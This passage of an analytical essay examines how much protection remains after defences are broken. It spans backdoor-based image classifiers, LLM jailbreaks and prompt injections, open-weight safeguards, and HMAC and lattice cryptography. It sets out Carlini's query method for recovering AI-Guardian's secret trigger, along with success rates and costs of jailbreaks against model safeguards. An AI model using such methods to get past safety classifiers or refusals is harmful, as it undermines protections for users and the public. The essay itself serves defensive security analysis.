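The defence uses a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular pattern in the picture, the trigger, sets off. The designers train the classifier $f$ to label ordinary pictures correctly. They also train it to give systematically wrong labels to pictures that carry the trigger, for instance "7" for every 3 and "1" for every 7. The server adds the trigger to each picture it receives, using the formula

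$$t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z,$$

where the mask $M$ determines which pixels to keep and the pattern $Z$ fills in the others. It then translates the wrong label back into the right one. If $P$ is the scrambling of the labels, the final answer is $P^{-1}(f(t(x)))$.

The attacker may have the classifier $f$ but not $M$, $Z$ or $P$. An adversarial example made for $f$ alone usually fails once the server adds the trigger. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger must stay secure and that the defence has no theoretical guarantee. Carlini quotes them as writing that attackers would "need to hack the server to obtain it".

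Carlini obtained all three secrets without hacking the server. To find the mask, he sent the defended classifier an all-black picture and then copies of it, each with a different pixel changed. If changing a pixel left the classifier's numerical scores identical, the trigger covered that pixel. MNIST pictures have 784 pixels, so this takes 785 queries. He needed no queries to work out how the labels were scrambled, because it is unusually easy to make the publicly available classifier change its answer from each digit to the one paired with it. Finally, he used pictures he had already sent to search for the pattern that best reproduced the server's scores.

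Each step recovered its secret exactly on all 100 models Carlini trained to test it. On the designers' own models, the complete attack made the classifier give the attacker's chosen wrong label for 92% of pictures and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Carlini summarises this as a fall in robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%.

The attack as described needs the classifier's scores to find the mask. Changing one pixel of a black picture almost never changes the final label, so an operator could block the search by returning only the label. This limits how far the 92% applies in practice.

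But the limit does little to support the original claim. According to Carlini, the attack stays within the threat model of the AI-Guardian paper, and the designers accept that it fools their defence. They had said that an attacker would have to break into the server, but Carlini only had to use it. He also developed an attack that required no queries, but left it out of the main paper because it worked less well, and he gives no success rate for it. An operator who hid the scores might therefore gain some protection, but might also have to hide the underlying classifier.

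Replacing the trigger regularly wouldn't help much either. The designers train the classifier to respond to one trigger, so each new trigger requires more training. An attacker can recover the new trigger with another 785 queries, which a busy service might not notice.

In the published tests of AI-Guardian, attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the picture, and less than 30% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2.0, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An attacker who can change pixels that much can replace any picture with any other, so the second rate should be 100%. The low rates showed that the attacks in the tests were not working properly.

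### How much protection secrecy gives

Most operators of real classifiers do not publish their models' parameters. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes much academic research on attacks a poor guide to practice. They report abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics. Their published material includes screenshots of 100 "evasive" phishing pages, which are fake websites made to steal passwords.

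Attackers who can only send queries may also do worse than published tests suggest. Some papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a study of attacks on commercial cloud services, finds that common mistakes in earlier work made such attacks look more efficient than they are.

Secrecy helps even more when outsiders can't query the system, as with network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of an attack in a company's traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an attacker normally has neither the detector's gradient nor permission to query it. It therefore regards most defences against gradient-based attacks as burdensome and of little benefit in this field.

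However, according to the same paper, the most practical attacks are simple, blind changes to the traffic. These require no knowledge of the detector, so hiding it does not stop them. The lack of gradient-based attacks in the real world is therefore weak evidence that secrecy works. Attackers may just have an easier method, and they could turn to harder ones if defenders blocked it.

An attacker without the gradient can also search by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best one. The gradient speeds up this search by showing which parts of the file matter. Hiding it means the attacker needs more attempts, so the protection depends on how many attempts the defender allows and whether anyone notices them.

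White-box tests are useful even if real attackers are less well equipped. Carlini and colleagues note in their testing guide that small changes can make a classifier that outperforms people on normal pictures do no better than random guessing. These tests therefore measure a gap between machines and people. This measurement is valid whether or not anyone wants to attack the classifier, but an operator can't use it to predict how many attacks to expect.

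Whether attackers will bother to adapt to a secret defence depends on what they gain. Let $K$ be the cost of working out how to beat it, $n$ the number of attacks planned, and $v$ the value of each success. If the success rate is $r_u$ without adapting and $r_a$ after adapting, a profit-seeking attacker adapts when

$$n\,v\,(r_a-r_u)>K.$$

If every miss counts as a success, an unaware attacker beats the dropout detector on photos 5% of the time. An informed attacker beats it about 98% of the time. If each success is worth $1 and adapting takes $500 of an expert's time, adapting pays off after about 540 attacks. Someone planning 50 attacks would not adapt, and the detector would still stop 95% of them.

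This protection can disappear suddenly if an expert publishes a working attack program, because $K$ then falls to almost nothing for everyone else. The operator may not notice, since successful adversarial examples look like ordinary pictures. A secret defence is therefore more useful if the operator has a replacement ready and an independent way of detecting fraud, such as customer complaints.

### AI systems that write attacks

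AI systems can reduce $K$ even if no expert publishes anything. In Carlini's work on AI-Guardian, GPT-4 wrote all the attack code from his instructions, so he didn't have to program but still had to understand the defence. He thought he could have written the code faster himself. The false starts came from his own bad ideas, which GPT-4 implemented as faithfully as the good ones.

AutoAdvExBench tested whether AI agents could break defences on their own. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after hours of work, which left 51 working implementations. They added 24 defences with deliberately simple code from an online course. Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to write a program that altered the pictures within a set limit. An attack counted as successful if it reduced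 the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

The best agent on research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and beat 11 of the 51 defences (21%). The best agent on the course exercises used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and beat 18 of 24 (75%), but it beat only 6 of the 51 research defences. General-purpose coding agents beat none of them. The successful agents followed a fixed sequence of steps that human attackers use, which makes it possible to see where the agents got stuck.

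| Step | Defences completed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
| Calculate a usable gradient | 22 |
| Make a successful one-step attack | 13 |
| Make a successful attack with many steps | 11 |

Twenty of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the agent had attacked anything. No agent beat any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version didn't have. So messy and outdated code protected some defences by accident. When a defence hid its gradient so that following it led nowhere, the agent never worked out how to get around this, although Athalye and colleagues had published solutions in 2018.

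The attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.51 per defence, or roughly $4.30 for each of the six real defences it beat. At that price, adapting to the dropout detector in the earlier example would pay off after five attacks instead of 540. But this average applies only to an attacker who doesn't mind which defences the agent beats. An attacker who has to beat one particular defence may pay for many attempts and still fail, if the agent always gets stuck at the same point.

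These results date from March 2025, and current agents would probably do much better, since most of the failures were programming problems. Evidence from ordinary software also suggests they would. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether agents could turn known security flaws into working attacks, with a limit of two hours each. With the standard defences switched off, an agent using Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases and one using GPT-5.5 in 120. Switching on the defences reduced success substantially, but some attacks still worked. Every attacker knows these defences, so their protection did not depend on secrecy.

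Agents can practise on image classifiers because a program can score each attempt by counting the pictures the classifier still labels correctly. The agent can keep changing its attack until that number falls. Defences of language models rarely offer such a clear measure. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the problems in this area are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older ones about small changes to pictures. A language model has no single task to secure, so researchers first have to agree on what counts as a successful attack. An automated attacker that relies on a score to improve its attack also needs that definition, but a criminal who wants one specific result does not.

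## Language-model defences: whether they can be beaten, and at what cost

Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, including questions about how to make a chemical weapon. A *jailbreak* is an attack by the user, who words or disguises a request so that the model answers anyway. In a *prompt injection*, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email, a web page or other material that the model reads and follows while working for the user. If the model has access to the user's accounts, it might send private files to a stranger.

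### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

The easiest way to test a defence is to collect attacks that worked on earlier models and count how many still work. This fixed (or static) test measures protection against people who copy old attacks. In an adaptive test, evaluators watch how the defence responds and keep revising their attacks. Researchers working on image classifiers came to expect adaptive tests after years of broken defences. Nasr and colleagues observe that most work on language models went back to fixed tests, or to general attack programs run with little computing power.

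"The Attacker Moves Second" (October 2025) reports adaptive tests of twelve defences, using automated searches and a contest with over 500 participants. The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds text to the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
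| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% each |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Uses a check that the attacker is not supposed to know | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | succeeded in every case |

Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Prompt injections got past these two defences as little as 1% of the time in a fixed test on simulated office tasks, and over 95% of the time in the adaptive test. Participants in the contest found another 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

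The 1% figure was accurate for people who reuse the attacks in that collection, but it was a poor guide to other attacks, partly because developers often build their defences around the same published attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

### What the twelve breaks leave undecided

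Nasr and colleagues aimed "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense", so their results don't show how much low-effort misuse the twelve defences stop. On a selection of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contest participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The contest result doesn't show how much low-effort misuse the defences stop either, because a defence counted as beaten if just one person out of 500 beat it.

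They disregard how much computation an attack takes, based on a comparison with cryptography. A cipher also relies on the computation needed to break it, but that amount is far beyond current technology. They argue that a defence does not offer this kind of security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in 24 hours. This is a sensible rule for when to call a defence secure, but needing a cluster for a day would still stop a casual attacker. It would not stop an intelligence service, and a criminal would rent the cluster if the attack worked on enough victims.

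Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They write that detectors are a useful but limited component, because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. They are more critical of defences that only add text to the instructions, because the same types of attack worked with or without them.

In their test of MELON, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded.

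A test with a small, stated budget better measures protection against casual attackers. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results from a test that allowed 15 attacks per attempt to hijack a model. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. An attacker who can try 15,000 times may do far better against Gemini, but the difference between the models still matters to anyone choosing one to read their email.

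### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that they had found one for every system they tested. On one leading system this took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. On another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak.

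The institute's experts beat every system, but the newer system took them about 40 times as long as the older one. This suggests that the newer system would stop many people who could beat the older one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

The 40-fold difference comes from only two systems, and both tests were about biological misuse, one of the best-defended topics. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, Xander Davies of the institute gave jailbreaking times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute attributes most of the rest to how much work each company put into its safeguards.

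Results from 2026 don't show a steady rise in the effort needed to jailbreak models. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

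In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates what a low-effort attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology. Its researchers collected over 60 publicly documented techniques and wrote software to combine them. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one on either would cost more than $14,200.

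GPT-5.6 thus did very well in FAR.AI's test and badly in the institute's. If an expert charges $200 an hour and needs six hours, a jailbreak costs $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's minimum. The two groups may have tested different versions, since OpenAI had blocked the institute's attacks before launch. FAR.AI's figure is also for a different kind of attacker, one who recombines known techniques, whereas the institute's experts invent new ones. Expertise made a large difference even in FAR.AI's own tests. On Grok, expert-guided combinations were a third of the attempts but produced 385 of the 448 universal jailbreaks.

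### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check conversations with Claude and block material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company paid outsiders to attack them. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get detailed answers to every question, of which there were ten in the first test and eight in the others.

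| Version | Effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | None |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One |
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 attempts | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| One check on question and answer together | 226,000 attempts | One, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage check | 569,000 attempts | None by paid testers |
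| Version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 attempts, about 1,736 hours | None |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and the rest come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless questions. The latest version refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, adds about 1% to computing costs.

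The 3,700 hours in the public demonstration are the total for all participants, so they don't show how long the winner worked. Some things were easier for participants than they would be for a real attacker. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally respond to attacks.

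The absence of universal jailbreaks in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Testers of the older system found four in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the newest version would produce 1.1 on average, and none about one time in three. Testers also found one partial but serious jailbreak in the newest version. At the older system's rate, the expected number would be 3.7, and one or fewer would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The newest version is probably better, but these tests can't establish by how much.

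The test results also reflect only the participants' attempts. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers for about $330. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack required 660,000 queries and worked on questions the researchers had not used to develop it. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have counted as a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme.

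The $330 covers only running the attack. Developing it took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute also used accounts exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary user sending so many suspicious queries would probably have been banned. It notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. The attack shows that a well-equipped expert team can beat the classifiers, but it is little evidence of whether the attackers they were designed to stop could do so.

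Some jailbreaks get past a defence but make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues used a difficult multiple-choice science exam to test two jailbreaks that disguised the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but only 32% under one jailbreak and 49% under the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the first jailbreak removed most of the expertise that an attacker would want. The institute's attack largely avoids this loss. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), it got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier on three Claude models, and reduced the models' performance by less than 5%.

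### When a higher cost protects

Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle if every attacker has to repeat it, but if one person posts the result, everyone else can copy it in a minute until the company blocks it.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose people looking for jailbreaks put in $w$ hours a day between them, finding one takes $H$ hours on average, and whoever finds one publishes it. The company blocks each published jailbreak after $D$ days. If discoveries come at random, the chance that a working jailbreak is public at a given moment is

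$$1-e^{-wD/H}.$$

The table uses the institute's two times and, as a very rough third value, the total hours from Anthropic's public demonstration.

| Hours to find one | 1 hour a day, blocked in a day | 100 hours a day, blocked in a day | 100 hours a day, blocked in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 7 hours | 13% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 3,700 hours | 0.03% | 3% | 56% |

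Increasing the time needed to break a defence from 10 minutes to seven hours helps a great deal if few people are trying and the company reacts quickly. If people spend a combined 100 hours a day trying, the increase makes no practical difference. That much effort is plausible for a popular model, since participants in Anthropic's demonstration together averaged over 500 hours a day when there was a prize.

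The model's assumption that finders always publish is pessimistic. Someone who wants to keep using a jailbreak has a reason to hide it, and if they do, the next attacker has to find their own. The institute withheld the code and some details of its automated attack to make it harder to copy. Even if someone released a finished program, the company could still look for accounts that send hundreds of thousands of similar queries, and the institute recommends this kind of monitoring.

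Companies have begun to rate jailbreaks partly by how easily others can copy them. In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores them on how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use, and how easily attackers can obtain them. On the last criterion, a published technique gets the highest score and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, released a draft with similar criteria in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

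Both scales give the lowest rating to a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Similarly, a strong safeguard achieves less when attackers can use another model instead. By FAR.AI's figures, an attacker who can manage with Grok 4.5 pays $58, however much it costs to jailbreak Claude Fable 5. Fable's safeguards then protect only against harm that requires abilities Grok lacks.

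That protection shrinks as other models catch up, but the delay may still be valuable. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", time for defenders to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. In December 2025, the institute estimated the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months.

### When anyone can download the model

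All these calculations assume that a company runs the model on its own computers, where it can filter requests, ban users, block new jailbreaks and switch the model off. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the United States government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that helped with a narrow range of cyberattacks. Anthropic later made the model available again.

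None of this works for an *open-weight* model, whose weights (parameters) anyone can download. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that the developer can no longer control who uses the model or what goes in and out of it. Users can delete the filters, and cheap, basic techniques remove the model's trained refusals. The developer also can't fix copies people already have, just as an artist can't replace the cloak on a downloaded picture. In the formula above, $D$ has no limit, so one published jailbreak works on those copies permanently. Davies says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

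A filter on an open-weight model can be worthless against jailbreaks, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the filter, but still useful against prompt injections. A company that runs the model as an email assistant wants the defence to work and will leave the filter on. Someone who sends the assistant a malicious email can't remove the filter, though they can download the same model and practise on it in private.

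Some researchers have tried to build safeguards into a model's weights so that the safeguards survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method for restricting knowledge about weapons and making refusals last. Its developers called it the first to withstand the demanding attacks in their tests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues examined safeguards of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and asked researchers to confine their claims to narrow, well-tested threat models.

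Later results support this advice. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that the designers of such safeguards assumed an attacker would have to retrain the model to teach it harmful behaviour. But models already learn a lot of harmful information in their original training, and an attacker may be able to extract it without retraining. On three sets of harmful requests, simpler, well-known attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

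Someone who can retrain a model can also type requests into it, so a defence against attackers who have the weights must also withstand ordinary jailbreaks. The earlier tests gave the attacker more access but tried only one way of using it. The low end of the range, 16%, suggests that some safeguards still stopped most requests in some tests. However, an attacker with a private copy can keep trying indefinitely without anyone noticing.

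*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead describes filtering dangerous material out of the data before the model is first trained. A jailbreak can't extract information that the model never learned, so this avoids the weakness that Kuo and colleagues identified. An attacker would have to find the missing material and either train the model on it or include it with the request. This would be a real obstacle for a novice who wanted the model because they lacked the material, but much less of one for an expert who already had it.

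The UK AI Security Institute describes the evidence for this kind of filtering as early and says it is unclear how precise and effective filtering can be in practice. Filtering probably suits some topics better than others. A developer may be able to remove papers on making viruses more dangerous without much loss to most users, but removing everything that helps people break into computers would also remove much of what programmers need to find and fix security flaws.

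## Two cases where the surviving protection can be proved

Estimates of how much effort it takes to jailbreak a chatbot hold only until another team does it faster. For a few defences the answer is firmer, because someone has proved that a particular kind of protection remains after a break. One is HMAC, a method of authenticating messages that still works even though hash functions used inside it have been broken. Another is a type of image classifier that comes with a certificate.

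### Collisions and preimages

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called its hash, which is used to identify the file. MD5, from 1991, produces 128-bit hashes, and SHA-1, from 1995, produces 160-bit hashes. There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash, but a good hash function makes such files impractical to find. A *collision* is a pair of different files with the same hash, and a *preimage* is a file that has a particular hash fixed in advance.

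Collisions are much easier to find than preimages, because the attacker can choose both files. With an $n$-bit hash, trial and error finds a preimage after about $2^n$ attempts but a collision after about $2^{n/2}$, since each new file's hash may match that of any earlier file. The table compares these figures with those for the best published attacks, measured in hash computations.

| | Collision, trial and error | Collision, best attack | Preimage, trial and error | Preimage, best attack |
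|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{18}$ | $2^{128}$ | $2^{123.4}$ |
| SHA-1 | $2^{80}$ | about $2^{61}$ | $2^{160}$ | none on the full function |

Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published the first MD5 collisions in 2004, and a laptop can now find one in under a second. The first SHA-1 collision came in 2017, when Marc Stevens, Elie Bursztein and colleagues produced two different PDF files with the same hash. This took 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-card time.

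Their two files had to begin identically. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin removed this restriction with a *chosen-prefix collision*, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and computes endings that make the hashes match. They spent about $75,000 renting 900 graphics cards for two months, and estimated that a repeat would cost about $45,000. They used the collision to make two encryption keys in different names, so that a signature vouching for one key was also valid for the other.

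The best published preimage attack on MD5, by Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki in 2009, is only about 24 times faster than trial and error. A machine computing $10^{21}$ hashes a second, roughly the speed of the whole Bitcoin network in 2025, would need more than 400 million years to carry it out.

### The certificate that Flame forged

In 2012, researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It spread with the help of an MD5 collision. A digital certificate states whose key something is and what the key may be used for, and the issuer signs only the certificate's hash. One of Microsoft's licensing services still used MD5 for this hash. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same hash, a harmless one and one that allowed them to sign software. They got the service to sign the harmless one, and Microsoft's signature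 was valid for both. An infected computer could then pose as a Windows Update server to other computers on its network and send them Flame, which Windows accepted as Microsoft's own software.

The forgers needed influence over both certificates. If they had started from one that Microsoft had issued to somebody else, they would have had to create a second file matching a hash they had not chosen, which the collision attack does not let them do. So a contract that an honest person wrote and signed with MD5 in 1995 is still safe from this kind of forgery, but one drafted by the other side may not be.

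### Where to put the key

Two people who share a secret key $K$ can use a hash function to authenticate messages. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. An attacker who lacks the key succeeds by producing a valid tag for a message that the sender never tagged.

Whether collisions help this attacker depends on where the key goes. MD5 processes its input in blocks of 64 bytes and updates a 128-bit internal state after each block, starting from a publicly known value. Suppose the tag is the hash of the message with the key appended. The attacker can find two messages offline that lead to the same state. MD5 then processes the key in the same way for both, so a tag for one message is valid for the other.

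Putting the key first causes a different problem. The hash is the hash function's final internal state, so an attacker who sees the tag can continue hashing from it and compute a valid tag for a longer message.

Mihir Bellare, Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk introduced HMAC in 1996. It uses the key twice:

$$\mathrm{HMAC}(K,m)=H\big((K\oplus \mathrm{opad})\,\|\,H((K\oplus \mathrm{ipad})\,\|\,m)\big).$$

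Here $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins two pieces of data, and $\oplus$ flips some bits of the key (padded to a full block) according to a fixed pattern. The two fixed patterns, ipad and opad, are different, so the inner and outer hashes begin with different secrets.

The inner hash is already in a secret state when it starts processing the message. An attacker searching for a collision needs that state to calculate how each candidate block would change it, and two messages that collide from the public starting value almost never collide from a secret one. The attacker could instead collect tags from the key's owner and wait for two to match. With MD5 that takes about $2^{64}$ tagged messages under a single key, and sending them over a gigabit line would take about 300,000 years. The outer hash hides the inner state, which stops the attacker from extending a message.

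An attack on RADIUS, a protocol that many companies and internet providers use to check logins against a central server, shows the difference. RADIUS authenticates the server's answers with an MD5 hash of the message followed by a shared secret. In *RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful* (2024), Sharon Goldberg, Miro Haller and colleagues computed a chosen-prefix collision in a few minutes and used it to turn the server's rejection of a login into an acceptance. As an immediate fix, they recommended requiring an existing optional field that contains an HMAC computed with MD5. This stops the attack without changing the hash function or the secret.

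### A proof that does without collision resistance

The original security proof for HMAC assumed that the hash function resisted collisions, at least when it started from a secret state. Wang's attacks made that assumption doubtful for MD5. Nobody had broken HMAC-MD5 in practice, but the proof no longer gave a good reason to trust it.

Bellare's *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC* (2006) gives a proof that concerns the compression function, the step that takes the current state and the next block and produces a new state. With the state treated as a secret key, the compression function is *pseudorandom* if someone who can submit blocks and see the results cannot tell it from a random function. In outline, the proof goes as follows.

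1. Take any two messages chosen before seeing any output. If the compression function is pseudorandom and the starting state is secret, the two messages almost certainly have different inner hashes. If they often had the same one, submitting them would be a way to tell the function from a random one.
2. While the inner hashes differ, the outer hash receives a new input each time, so its outputs look random. They give the attacker no help in finding two messages that do collide.
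3. The tags therefore look random too, and an attacker can do little better than guess the tag of a new message.

HMAC derives both of its secrets from one key, so Bellare also had to assume that the compression function's output still looks random under two keys related in this way.

The proof's assumptions do not include collision resistance, so the protection survives even though that property has failed. An ordinary collision search starts from a known state, so finding a collision does not show that the function can be distinguished from a random one when the state is secret.

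However, nobody has proved that MD5's compression function is pseudorandom, and methods for finding collisions can also help to attack that assumption. In 2007, Pierre-Alain Fouque, Leurent and Phong Nguyen showed how to use these methods to recover the secret key of HMAC-MD4, which is built on MD5's predecessor, with about $2^{88}$ tagged messages and $2^{95}$ computations. That is impractical, but it is much less than the $2^{128}$ attempts it should take to guess a 128-bit key. In 2009, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed how to distinguish HMAC-MD5 from an HMAC built on a random function after about $2^{97}$ messages, but their attack does not let anyone forge a tag.

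### Why standards bodies still want HMAC-MD5 gone

RFC 6151, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2011 advice on MD5, rules out MD5 for digital signatures. It says that removing HMAC-MD5 from existing protocols is less urgent, because the known attacks do not seem to make HMAC-MD5 vulnerable in practice, but that new protocols should not include it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has made a similar distinction for SHA-1. It stopped allowing federal agencies to create signatures with SHA-1 but still allowed HMAC-SHA-1. In December 2022, it announced that all use of SHA-1 should stop by the end of 2030, citing increasingly severe attacks on its other applications.

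This advice is compatible with Bellare's proof. HMAC-SHA-256 needs little more computation, and its compression function has no comparable record of attacks, so a designer gains almost nothing by relying on the weaker function. If a program keeps MD5 for HMAC, a later programmer can also more easily use it for something that does need collision resistance. A component can therefore be worth replacing even when nobody can exploit its weakness, so the recommendation to retire HMAC-MD5 is not evidence that attackers can forge its tags.

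### The lattice attack of November 2026

A more recent result weakened a property that the security proofs do use. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are 2024 NIST standards for agreeing on secret keys and signing data, respectively. They are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break the older RSA and elliptic-curve methods. Their security depends on certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. Both use *module lattices*, whose extra algebraic structure makes the computations faster.

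On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found. The main one presents a quantum algorithm for some module-lattice problems. It had shared them two weeks earlier with several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, 21 cryptographers who serve in a personal capacity. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm's running time is roughly

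$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured component, $k$ is the number of components, and $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in $k$. For a fixed $k$ this grows much more slowly than an exponential such as $2^{n/2}$. The result is *asymptotic*: it describes what happens as $n$ becomes very large.

A made-up example shows why such an attack can be useless at ordinary sizes. Suppose the old attack takes $2^{n/2}$ steps and the new one takes $2^{20(\log_2 n)^2}$. At $n=65{,}536$, the new attack is far faster, taking $2^{5{,}120}$ steps instead of $2^{32{,}768}$. But at $n=256$ it takes $2^{1{,}280}$ steps, while the old attack takes only $2^{128}$, so nobody would use the new one.

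ML-KEM and ML-DSA both have $n=256$. CIRG optimised the attack with the help of AI models and found that it would need far more than $2^{1{,}000}$ quantum operations against the smallest versions. Earlier attacks need many fewer operations but are still far out of reach. The standards raise the security level by increasing $k$ while keeping $n$ fixed, and a larger $k$ increases the number of operations the new attack needs. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standardised lattice schemes use sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024, while the attack needs extremely large ones.

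CIRG nevertheless thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon. The attack is fast because it uses the kind of algebraic structure found in the standards. The best practical attacks had essentially ignored that structure, so researchers have a new approach to refine. CIRG also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and take slightly less than exponential time. It leaves open whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to attack the sizes people use. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried to extend its attack to widely used systems and could not. Anthropic still said that the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

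*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) rightly argues that weakening the assumption behind a cryptographic system need not break the system. ML-KEM is an example. Its security proof assumes that a module-lattice problem is hard, and the new attack is on that family of problems. ML-KEM is still protected because the attack at $n=256$ needs far more computation than anyone could perform. This protection is less certain than HMAC's, because a sufficiently efficient lattice attack would break ML-KEM, whereas Bellare's proof for HMAC remains valid however easy it becomes to find MD5 collisions.

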